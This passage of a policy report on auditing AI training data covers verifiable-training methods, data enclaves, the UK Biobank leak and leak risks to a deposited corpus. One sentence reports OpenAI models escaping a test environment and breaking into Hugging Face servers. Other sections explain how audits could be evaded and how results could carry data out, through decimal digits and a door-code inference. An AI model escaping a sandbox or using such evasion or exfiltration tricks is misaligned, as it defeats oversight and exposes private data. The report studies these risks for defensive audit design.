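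*Verde* (2025) describes software that always adds numbers in the same order. Two companies run the same training job, and if their results differ, a referee reruns only the small piece where they diverge. Running the job twice at least doubles the cost, and the slower fixed-order arithmetic raises it further.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of arithmetic to train a 1.61-billion-parameter model. They published all the pretraining data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can download a checkpoint, replay a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the result exactly matches the published one. Nobody could replay the whole run on one such machine, so the team wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

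Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, and almost seven times slower when the system also hashed every step. The team expects to remove most of the hashing delay. They also used less precise numbers to save time, and trained on about a tenth as much data as a comparable Olmo model, which scores better on standard tests. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for an audit.

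Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report a much smaller delay. Their system slowed the training of models with up to 2.02 billion parameters by at most 19 percent. It records each update as it happens, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random. In their tests, it almost always detected additions of data large enough to poison a model, which the method of Choi and colleagues could not do reliably.

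The undeclared data in those tests was spread evenly over the run. If it touched 250 separate updates, replaying 1 percent of all updates would expose it about 92 percent of the time, but the chance would fall to 1 percent if a developer could fit it all into one update. The system also relies on a small scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge what this program does, though a well-funded company would have a strong reason to try. They mention a slower cryptographic alternative that doesn't need this assumption.

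Researchers have audited fine-tuning on larger models. Xia and colleagues tested their system on LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters. A random audit caught a falsely reported update size, and separate checks of particular steps caught false loss reports and skipped updates. In other tests, they replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tried to save time by checking the steps with the oddest statistics first. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent when the fault was a wrong learning rate, which makes updates too large or too small. But skipped updates rarely had odd statistics, and the audit then took 38 percent longer than with random checks.

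### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer prove that the deposited corpus is the one it trained on without showing the corpus to anyone. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a proof that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. The developer carries out the training calculations and produces a certificate that anyone can check quickly. A developer that skipped a step or used other data would have almost no chance of producing a certificate that passed.

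Producing the certificate takes far more computation than the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. Liu and Sharma cite another that takes less than a second per update, but for a model with only 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of language models, which keeps most of the weights fixed, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls such fine-tuning the natural place to start.

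Liang and colleagues made faster proofs for much larger models by instead proving how well a model predicts a given text. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, then produces the proof. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could prevent a developer from swapping in a different model for a safety test, but it gives no evidence of what data the model was trained on. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs could eventually cover frontier training runs. They also note that rules based on training compute still depend on developers' own reports.

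Trusted hardware, meaning processors that isolate a computation and sign evidence of which program ran, would be faster. A training program on such a processor could hash each batch as it used it, and the processor's signature would show that nobody had altered the program. Scale has been the main limit. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the protection on GPUs as confined to one GPU at a time, while a frontier run uses hundreds or thousands. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that extended it to several linked GPUs, which is still far short of a whole training cluster.

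Some designs need only a little trusted hardware. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), fine-tuning runs on ordinary machines that record hashes of the intermediate results, and a trusted processor later recomputes selected pieces. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar split, which is useful because training entirely on trusted processors is often impractical. All such evidence is only as reliable as the trusted hardware, and according to *OVIG* (2026), attackers may still find ways around that hardware's isolation.

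### Was anything else used?

If an auditor could replay every training step exactly, from random starting weights to the finished model, they could prove both that the developer used the deposited corpus and that it used nothing else. With sampled checks, an auditor may be confident that the model was trained on the deposited corpus without knowing whether it was also trained on other data.

Even a perfect replay confirms only the tokens, not where they came from, so a developer could keep the text of a pirated book and change its recorded source. It also doesn't show that a teacher model wrote the synthetic examples, or what that teacher was trained on. The developer could also train one model on the deposited corpus, fine-tune it on other data and release the second version. An auditor therefore has to match the weights in public use to the final checkpoint, which requires access to the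 developer's servers if the weights are secret.

Some researchers want to monitor the computers used for training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record network traffic and commit to the records, so that auditors can later recompute random samples of the work on isolated machines. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a way to show that a data centre is not doing frontier training, without revealing what it is doing. These methods might expose a large hidden run, but a short fine-tuning run on a few hundred bad examples would need so little computing power that a developer could do it in another, unmonitored building.

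### Evidence that has to be fixed in time

A custodian can set up storage checks at any time after the deposit, but much of the evidence about training exists for only a moment.

| When | What the developer should commit to | What goes wrong if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The data with its sources, the code, the settings and the seed | It can choose a corpus that suits the finished model |
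| At each training step | The batch, and the weights before and after | It can put undeclared data between checkpoints |
| In each round of reinforcement learning | The tasks, transcripts and rewards, before the weights change | A rerun produces different transcripts |
| At release | The weights that users will get | The auditor may examine a different model |

The commitments are tiny, but the checkpoints they refer to must be complete. Xia and colleagues point out that an auditor can't restart training exactly from the weights alone. The auditor also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, the state of its random number generator, the current learning rate and the position in the data. A developer that discards these to save space can't recover them from the weights.

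The auditor must choose which steps to check only after the developer has sealed the records. Otherwise, the developer could be honest in just those steps. Xia and colleagues propose basing the choice on a value from a public source of random numbers, published after the sealing, so that neither side could predict or pick it. Their prototype doesn't do this yet and generates its own random numbers after the sealing.

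For models that already exist, developers have mostly missed the chance to create the strongest evidence. A developer could still deposit its data and publish a fingerprint, which would reveal later changes but not earlier ones. If it also kept its checkpoints and the order of the data, an auditor could run the memory tests, as Choi and colleagues did on the Pythia models, whose developers had published both. If only the final weights and a collection of documents remain, the auditor has to fall back on membership inference, which works well on whole collections but poorly on single documents. It also can't reveal documents that the developer left out and the auditor has never seen.

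## How do statistical agencies and biobanks give access without giving away data?

Auditors can use an authentic deposit only if the custodian lets them examine it, but each person given access could leak data. Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because economists want to analyse tax and census records that the agencies have promised to keep confidential. Biobanks, which hold samples and health records from volunteers, face it too.

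Many agencies follow the Five Safes, a framework the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published in 2003 with four elements. The ONS now applies all five in its enclave.

| Element | What it means at the ONS |
|---|---|
| Safe people | Researchers have training and accreditation |
| Safe projects | The research is ethical and benefits the public |
| Safe settings | Researchers use secure technology in approved locations |
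| Safe data | Staff remove identifying details before anyone gets access |
| Safe outputs | Staff check that results don't identify anyone |

The elements can partly make up for each other. An agency that can't remove every identifying detail from its data can admit fewer people or make them work in a locked room.

### One researcher's path

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run secure labs where outside researchers analyse confidential records. There were 37 of these labs in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*.

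Suppose an economist wants to know whether small manufacturers lay off workers after losing their largest customer. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) requires her to first write a proposal that names the datasets she needs and explains how the project would benefit the bureau's data programmes. She must also have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. If the bureau approves the project, it can grant her Special Sworn Status, which binds her to confidentiality for life and makes her liable to the same penalties as its employees: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

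The researcher gets a badge and mustn't let anyone else into the lab. Her terminal has no hard drive and connects to servers elsewhere, so the lab holds none of the bureau's confidential files. She can't use the internet or bring in a laptop or memory stick. If she needs her own data or code, staff upload it for her. Browsing the records out of curiosity is illegal. Some projects qualify for remote access.

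Suppose she finds that layoffs do rise. Until the bureau clears the result, she can't discuss it outside the lab, even with her co-author. Her request for clearance contains the results, a memo that explains them, and statistics about the firms behind each number. Each sample must include a minimum number of firms. She must also report how concentrated each sample is, since one giant firm could account for most of a total.

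The same rules cover samples that a reader could work out by subtraction. If a researcher reported average sales of $10.2 million for 50 firms and $10 million for 49 of them, a reader could calculate that the remaining firm sold $20 million. The bureau therefore keeps a running count of everything she releases from a sample, and splitting a large request into several small ones doesn't avoid extra review. It often requires her to add random noise to results about small areas.

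Clearance typically takes at least six weeks, and the bureau then emails the researcher her results. It is quicker if she needs only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. Fees vary by centre, but she can return without further charge to do a reasonable amount of work that a journal's reviewers request. Before she gets her final results, she has to document what the project did for the bureau. Her files stay on the server for two years and then go to long-term storage so that others can reproduce the work.

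### The Secure Research Service

The ONS runs a similar enclave in the UK called the Secure Research Service. It had 868 current projects in July 2026, including 254 started in the previous 12 months. *SOAR*, a project page from the British research infrastructure programme DARE UK, reports more than 5,000 accredited researchers and more than 140 datasets.

Two people independently check every output by hand before it leaves. This takes so much skilled labour that the ONS spent 14 months, with a grant of £46,760, testing software to do part of the checkers' work without replacing them.

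The service also publishes a catalogue describing its datasets and the restrictions on each. An AI custodian could do the same for its deposits, so auditors could see what kinds of records it held before applying to use them.

### Copyrighted books and archived websites

The closest precedent for a corpus of copyrighted text comes from HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries with millions of scanned books. Its research centre lets scholars analyse the books in a "data capsule", a virtual computer with two modes. In maintenance mode, the scholar can go online and install software but can't open the protected books. In secure mode, the scholar can open the books but has no internet connection. Staff review the results before releasing them.

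HathiTrust lets scholars count words, trace the spread of a phrase or train a classifier on copyrighted books, but not read substantial parts of a book for its content. It calls this non-consumptive research. The rule would suit an auditor searching for test questions, but not one who had to read 40 web pages to find out which gave a dangerous dose and why. Most web pages are short, so reading one properly often means reading all of it.

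National libraries also keep copies of the web. The British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026) explains that anyone can search the archive online, but that most of the sites can be opened only in the reading rooms of certain libraries. It also explains that after a cyber-attack in 2023, the library recovered the archive's data but had to rebuild the systems that gave access to it. When the archive returned in October 2026, users could search only pages collected before December 2022. A similar attack on a corpus custodian might leave auditors without access for three years, even if no data were lost.

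### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank holds genetic, imaging and health data on about 500,000 volunteers. From 2012, it let approved researchers download the data after removing names and other direct identifiers. The genome sequences were too large to download, so it opened an online platform to researchers in 2021. In 2024, it made the platform the only way for most researchers to get data. It marked its own files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves because they needed results for their papers, and nobody checked what those files contained.

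According to the Oversight Committee's report, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank on 14 April 2026 that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

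The listing in the tip-off advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as buyers, got screenshots from the seller and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

Another listing offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' coded identifiers. The identifiers matched those of a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the project's leader obtained a dataset from the seller, UK Biobank traced it to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee found no clear explanation of how the Beijing project's identifiers got into the listing.

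A monitoring company obtained an extract of the data from the remaining listing, and UK Biobank traced it to Tongji Hospital. The project's leader said a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account to access and export the data.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data on the platform and then exported it. The platform blocked exports of the original files but treated the altered versions as the researchers' own results. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. However, the committee acknowledges that most of this account comes from the hospitals and that UK Biobank had little opportunity to check it. On 25 April another informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese training company, of using participants' records, but UK Biobank couldn't match the sample dataset to any project.

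UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, which stopped analyses already running. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them, and some worried about missing thesis deadlines and funding milestones. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they wanted to leave the study.

### The nine recommendations

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
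2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its data and systems.
4. Review the whole process for granting access, including penalties for misuse.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and leaked data.
6. Make researchers delete the data they have downloaded, and audit whether they have done so.
7. Prevent anyone from taking participants' records off the platform.
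8. Commission research on how easily someone could identify participants, including with new AI models.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The seventh requires an "airlock", where UK Biobank holds each file until a person or program has checked it. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it had begun buying an automated system before the incident. It had also agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 not to put family doctors' records on the platform until such checks were in place.

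### How far reopening has gone

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, but its chief executive later announced a phased return from September. Under the plan in Collins's *UKB-RAP* (2026), researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download results. Limited manual checks would follow later in 2026, and an automated system by early 2027. Every project would get six extra months. Researchers were still asking for access in mid-September.

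On 22 October Collins said an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met security requirements. UK Biobank still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November. The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an event notice from 26 November that refers to the dataset "reopening" in stages but gives no date for the return of access. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release of new data in the first half of 2027.

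### Did the enclave fail?

The incident could be taken as evidence that enclaves don't work. UK Biobank vetted institutions and researchers, trained them and made their employers sign contracts, yet outsiders got in with borrowed logins and took data. Its monitoring missed the listings, and an independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have found them without the tip-off. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year.

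But many of the earlier leaks came from copies that researchers had downloaded under the old system and then posted by accident, often along with their code. About 700 institutions still hadn't confirmed that they had deleted their copies. This is good evidence against handing out copies, but not much evidence for or against enclaves. Rocher preferred a stricter enclave, such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and the records stay within the health service.

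The other explanation is that UK Biobank's platform lacked output checking, a standard part of an enclave. UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes, but by "safe outputs" it meant that staff reviewed researchers' publications. By the time a paper appears, its author could have had a copy of the data for a year. In March, before the incident, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, noted that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. Andrew Morris, who directs Health Data Research UK, called output checking "a critical safeguard". The government still supported the framework in July, when the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which, according to BioNews, focuses on the Five Safes.

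The missing output check better explains how the data got out. A competent checker at the ONS or the Census Bureau would have stopped a table with a row for each participant. But the committee goes too far when it concludes that, with output checking, the incident "should no longer be possible". Someone with a borrowed login could still photograph records on the screen. Ordinary output checking mainly guards against honest mistakes, and a thief who knew the rules could try to disguise the data.

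UK Biobank did not check users' files by hand because it had tens of thousands of users and thought this would be too slow and expensive. It estimated that it would need 80 checkers for 28,582 researchers, or about 360 researchers per checker. A corpus custodian might have only a few dozen auditors at a time, so even a small custodian could check their files far more thoroughly.

Stricter rules can also impede research. Louise Thomas, who develops methods for analysing medical images, said in the same collection of comments that some of her work wasn't feasible on the platform and would stop if researchers couldn't take images elsewhere. UK Biobank had given about 200 institutions exemptions from its ban on downloads, often lasting until the end of 2026. An AI custodian would face similar pressure to grant exemptions if its enclave lacked the computing power auditors needed, and each exemption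 would create another copy that could leak.

### What an AI audit could copy

Most of the rules about people would transfer easily. A custodian could train auditors, check them for ties to the developer or its rivals, and give each one a login that works only when they are physically present. The Census Bureau's residency rule would transfer poorly, though, because it would exclude most foreign regulators, even those from countries where the AI model is sold.

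The bureau also has complete discretion over whom it admits, because researchers are there to help it with its work. It would be unacceptable for a developer to have the same power over an audit. A better model is a lesser-known ground for Special Sworn Status, which covers people whom federal law requires to audit or investigate the bureau. A custodian could likewise be required to admit any auditor who had been appointed by a regulator and had passed the security checks.

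Project approval would need more changes. The Census Bureau approves particular datasets for a particular purpose, rarely allows a project to expand, and won't release results outside the project's scope. But an auditor's findings may lead to data outside the original approval. For example, an auditor who starts with web pages about a drug may find that the pages are correct and that the fault lies in a reward used during reinforcement learning. Waiting months for a new approval would seriously hinder the audit, so the custodian would need someone authorized to widen an investigation within days and record the reason.

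An AI audit also differs from census research in its purpose. Researchers in a census enclave may produce only statistics about groups, and nobody may use the data to make a decision about a particular person or business. An AI audit is meant to reach a conclusion about one business, and a regulator may act on that conclusion.

Secure settings transfer best to an archive of training data. Auditors could work at terminals without internet access while the corpus stayed on the custodian's servers. They would need much more computing power than economists do, because secure labs offer a limited range of statistical software, while an auditor may want to train several reference models. The custodian would therefore need powerful processors next to the data. Auditors would also bring their own tools, which HathiTrust's two modes would let them install before opening the corpus. But a malicious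 program could damage the archive or help someone steal from it. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that the platform's new controls will cover uploads from untrusted sources as well as downloads.

The custodian should also avoid relying on a single platform that it would have to close to everybody after a breach. If each investigation had its own isolated workspace and logins, the custodian could often close only the affected workspace and let the other investigations continue.

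### Text that staff can't de-identify

The "safe data" element is the hardest to apply to training data. UK Biobank can replace a participant's name with a code, leave out rare occupations and give a home's location only to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. It withholds unedited free text from linked health records, because a doctor's notes can contain anything. A training corpus consists largely of free text, about people who never volunteered for a study. Even UK Biobank's tables aren't perfectly safe. Rocher described a demonstration by the Guardian in which two facts about a participant could be enough to find their record, although UK Biobank points out that the participant had cooperated.

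Software could remove names, phone numbers and addresses from the web pages, but it would miss some, and anyone could paste an unusual sentence into a search engine to find the original page and its author. Removing names would also prevent some audits. The dentist whose arrest appeared in the corpus needs an auditor to search for his name. Edited text would no longer match its fingerprints, and nobody could use it to replay the training run. Removing names would also leave copyrighted text, such as novels, in the corpus.

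A custodian could offer a redacted copy for routine work and keep the original for cases that need it. Most of the protection would still have to come from the other four elements, especially limits on what each auditor could read. An auditor could get a count of the test questions in the corpus without opening a document. Someone tracing the drug dose would need to read individual pages, but only those that a search or attribution method had selected. The custodian could record each page the auditor opened and ask about any that seemed unrelated to the case.

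### Results about a single document

The rules for checking outputs would also need rewriting. Statistical agencies protect people by releasing results about groups, but an auditor's most important finding may concern one document. The Census Bureau counts even revealing that a firm is in the data as a disclosure, whereas an audit for contamination or pirated books is meant to determine whether specific material is in the data.

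A custodian could release many results under rules like the bureau's. The share of a benchmark that appears in the corpus, or the average effect of removing a dataset, would rarely expose anyone. The bureau has a faster route for releasing the direction of an effect, and the custodian could use a similar one for yes-or-no answers, such as whether the developer's filter had run as described. If a finding depended on a particular page, the custodian could give the page to a regulator or court in confidence and publish only a description. Reference models would need special care, because the UK Biobank committee warned that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them. A six-week wait would be acceptable for an academic paper but too long for evidence that a model in public use was recommending dangerous doses.

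### When the depositor is under investigation

Statistical agencies and biobanks want approved researchers to find something useful in their data, but an AI developer may lose customers or face a fine because of what an auditor finds. So the developer shouldn't be able to choose the auditor, limit the questions or block the results. It could fairly ask to see a draft and point out trade secrets, as long as somebody else decided what to remove.

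The custodian would also have to keep the auditors' activity secret from the developer. UK Biobank relies on logs to detect misuse, and a corpus custodian would want even more detailed ones. But a developer who saw in the logs that an auditor had searched for one drug and then opened the scores from a particular reward would know what the auditor suspected, perhaps in time to change the model before the audit finished. If the developer hosted the enclave on its own servers, it might read those logs without anyone knowing.

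## How could a deposited corpus leak?

A deposit creates a second copy of data that the developer would otherwise keep to itself. It also includes the documentation, filter code and mixture weights that auditors need to make sense of the corpus years later, and these would be just as useful to a thief.

### What a thief would gain

Most of the raw web text has little value to a thief, because anyone can download Common Crawl. The recipe is worth far more, because it sets out which documents to keep, how often to repeat them, and which answers to reward. Developers find good recipes by running many experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research computing. Experiments make up much of the rest, and a rival with the recipe could skip some of them.

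Fine-tuning data is expensive because experts write it. Mercor, a startup that recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature, supplies such data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Hackers broke into Mercor in spring 2026. The breach may have exposed how the three developers train their models, so Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). The breach also exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and at least seven class actions followed (OECD, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, 2026).

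A full deposit could contain a large amount of personal information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that some developers, or their parent companies, also run social networks and video sites, and may train on what users post there. The deposit would also include data that developers filtered out of training, including private documents.

The documents rejected by filters may also include hazardous material, already gathered in one place. Hazardous documents are very rare in ordinary web text, so a thief would have to search for them there. A folder of everything that a biology filter removed would save the thief most of that work.

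### Stolen data and stolen weights

A stolen corpus is harder to use than stolen weights, which can be run at once on a few rented servers. The thief would still have to train a model, which at the frontier takes an enormous amount of computing power, so only large companies and states could make full use of the data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of giving outsiders access. It rates access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough to build a similar model, and gives it no rating for theft of the model itself. It rates permission to read the weights as a high risk for theft and a medium risk for reconstruction. The ratings are rough, and Google funded the work, but the distinction between stealing a model and reconstructing one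 is sensible.

A developer could still argue that losing the recipe is worse than losing a model, because a stolen model soon falls behind, while a good recipe improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Rivals that already own the computers lack only the knowledge of what to train on. If the thief were a less careful company or a hostile state, it might catch up, and careful developers would then feel pressure to spend less time on safety. A developer can't replace a leaked recipe as it would a leaked password. The developer would bear most of the commercial loss, although the public would get most of the benefit from the audits. A custodian with deposits from five developers would also be a more attractive target than any one of them, and each developer would depend on security it didn't control.

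The risk that a leak would expose a developer's training recipe is a serious objection to deposit, and a decisive one if the custodian's security is weak. But Bucknall and colleagues say developers may also want secrecy to avoid liability for copyright infringement or to hide their mishandling of data. Recipes also lose value as methods change, so a developer could deposit only a fingerprint of its newest recipe and hand over the recipe a year later. Until then, though, auditors couldn't fully investigate the model that most people were using.

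If the deposit includes checkpoints, which are model weights, a thief who took everything would get the finished model and the means to improve on it. The custodian should therefore keep checkpoints on separate machines, under separate keys, and combine them with the data only when an audit needs both.

### Ways in and out

The Mercor hackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software. A custodian would face the same danger every time an auditor brought in a tool. It would also depend on the security of its suppliers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers. The first exposed credentials. In the second, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines,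 and they reached customers' datasets. An AI system could also be the intruder. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

Staff have the easiest access. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. Outsiders have also used borrowed logins to enter UK Biobank's platform, and this kind of access is harder to trace to a person. Attackers can also steal the credentials that software uses. In 2025, they stole the digital tokens that a sales chatbot used to connect to its customers' systems, and used them to copy large amounts of company data.

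Many leaks happen without an attacker. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that a storage area belonging to the AI company 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The files totaled 22.7 terabytes, more than half the size of the Olmo 3 web pool. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious person found them. Hurel and colleagues also describe how a contractor left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder open to anyone with the link, and how Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network after the company sent it to approved researchers.

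The corpus could also leak on its way to the custodian or from any backup. The developer can encrypt the data before it leaves and send the key by another route, so that anyone who finds a lost disk can't read it. The custodian has to protect backups as carefully as the original and keep a backup of the keys somewhere else.

The corpus's size gives it some protection, because copying 150 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take two weeks, and a custodian that monitored its outgoing traffic should notice. But the filter code, the mixture weights and the instructions to raters might fit on a memory stick. A limit on traffic would therefore mainly protect the public web text, which is the part of the corpus that least needs protection.

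### Results that carry text out

An auditor's findings have to leave the enclave, and they may contain protected text. A checker at a statistical agency can usually test a table of average sales against fixed rules about group size without knowing the subject.

Suppose an auditor asks to release a list of the 100 documents that most influenced the model's answer about the drug. Each row describes one document, so no minimum group size can make the list safe. The text may be private or under copyright. Even if the auditor removes the text, the web addresses and scores show which sources the developer used and which mattered most. The checker would have to read the documents, judge what a stranger could infer from each row, and decide how much of the list is needed to support the finding. A summary would often be enough, such as "31 of the 100 came from discussion forums", but a regulator who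 wanted to contact the source of the error would need the address.

Ordinary-looking numbers can also hide text. A table of 50 averages, each with ten decimal places, has 500 decimal digits. A dishonest auditor could use them to smuggle out 250 letters at two digits per letter, enough for a name and address. Rounding every average to two decimal places cuts this to 50 letters. A checker who reran the auditor's code and read it line by line would probably catch the trick, but this is much slower than looking at a table. Nobody can check a reference model's weights by reading them, so the safest rule is to keep such models inside the enclave.

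### A door code in 26 questions

Many small results can together reveal information that no single result does. Suppose the corpus contains a leaked list of tenants with the line "Ana Reis, door code 4827". The custodian doesn't let an auditor read documents but will say how many contain a given string. An auditor checking whether the developer's filter removed private data has a good reason to request these counts.

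| Strings the auditor asks about | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Reis, door code | 1 | 1 |
| The same, followed by 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0 each time | 4 |
| Followed by 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Followed by 40 to 47 | 0 each time | 8 |
| Followed by 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Followed by 480 or 481 | 0 each time | 2 |
| Followed by 482 | 1 | 1 |
| Followed by 4820 to 4826 | 0 each time | 7 |
| Followed by 4827 | 1 | 1 |

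The auditor learns the code after 26 questions, although there are 10,000 possible codes. The same method works for sentences, and a language model could speed it up by suggesting likely next words.

If the custodian refused to give any count below ten, the auditor could still ask how many documents contain either "Lisbon town hall" or "Ana Reis, door code 4". If 500 documents mention the town hall and the answer is 501, her door code starts with 4. To prevent this, the custodian would need a running count like the Census Bureau's that also covers anyone who might be working with the auditor.

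### The EleutherAI trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tried a different arrangement, in which the auditor writes a program and the data holder runs it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the trial. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents: part of a public web collection, part of a public set of fine-tuning examples, and a private dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute containing a lot of sensitive biology text. The trial tested whether an outsider could, without reading the data, find out if it covered three biological agents. OpenMined chose fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

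The evaluator received mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it through PySyft, OpenMined's software. EleutherAI could read the code and either approve it or ask for changes. The approved program ran on EleutherAI's side, on the real data. It scored each document by how often the search terms appeared in it, giving extra weight to terms that were rare in the collection.

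The program flagged about 60 documents. Precision is the share of returned documents that were about the agent, and recall is the share of all documents about the agent that the search returned.

| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

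The search for "subtilis" worked well, probably because people write the name in only a few ways. For "RSV", eight or nine of every ten documents returned were irrelevant, and the search missed 40 percent of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents. A search by meaning would probably do better, but OpenMined was testing the procedure more than the search.

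The organisers could calculate the recall figures only because they already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this for a frontier corpus, and an auditor who couldn't read the documents might run a poor search, find little, and wrongly conclude that the corpus contained little of concern. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search performs before they submit it, and suggests that the data holder could release a small sample of documents to help them improve it.

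The trial protected the data well but the auditor's independence poorly, because EleutherAI approved the code, saw the results first and released only a summary. That was reasonable between partners, but a developer under investigation shouldn't have such powers. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that every use of OpenMined's system up to then had let the owner refuse any question, and suggest that legislation could require owners to allow important research. With a corpus in custody, the custodian could review the code and results instead of the developer. OpenMined also deferred proving that the program had run as written, on the promised data.

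### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is meant to provide part of that proof, and to hide the data from whoever owns the computer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. Whenever a protected program starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so a cloud company that copied the memory couldn't read it. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the operating system up, and signs the hashes. The custodian compares them with the hashes of software it has already inspected, and sends the corpus only if they match.

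The custodian still has to trust the chipmaker, which wrote the lowest layers of software and keeps them secret, and trust that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't collude against it. It also has to check each program before approving it, since trusted hardware will run an approved program even if it prints private text from the corpus, such as Ana Reis's door code.

In 2024, OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a model was tested on a set of biology questions on a protected Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud. Both sides approved the code, the hardware supplied signed evidence of the software it was running, and the result went only to the researcher who had asked for it. The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and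 run the test, though Beers and Toner give "under two hours" for the run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't protect anything confidential. The model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset.

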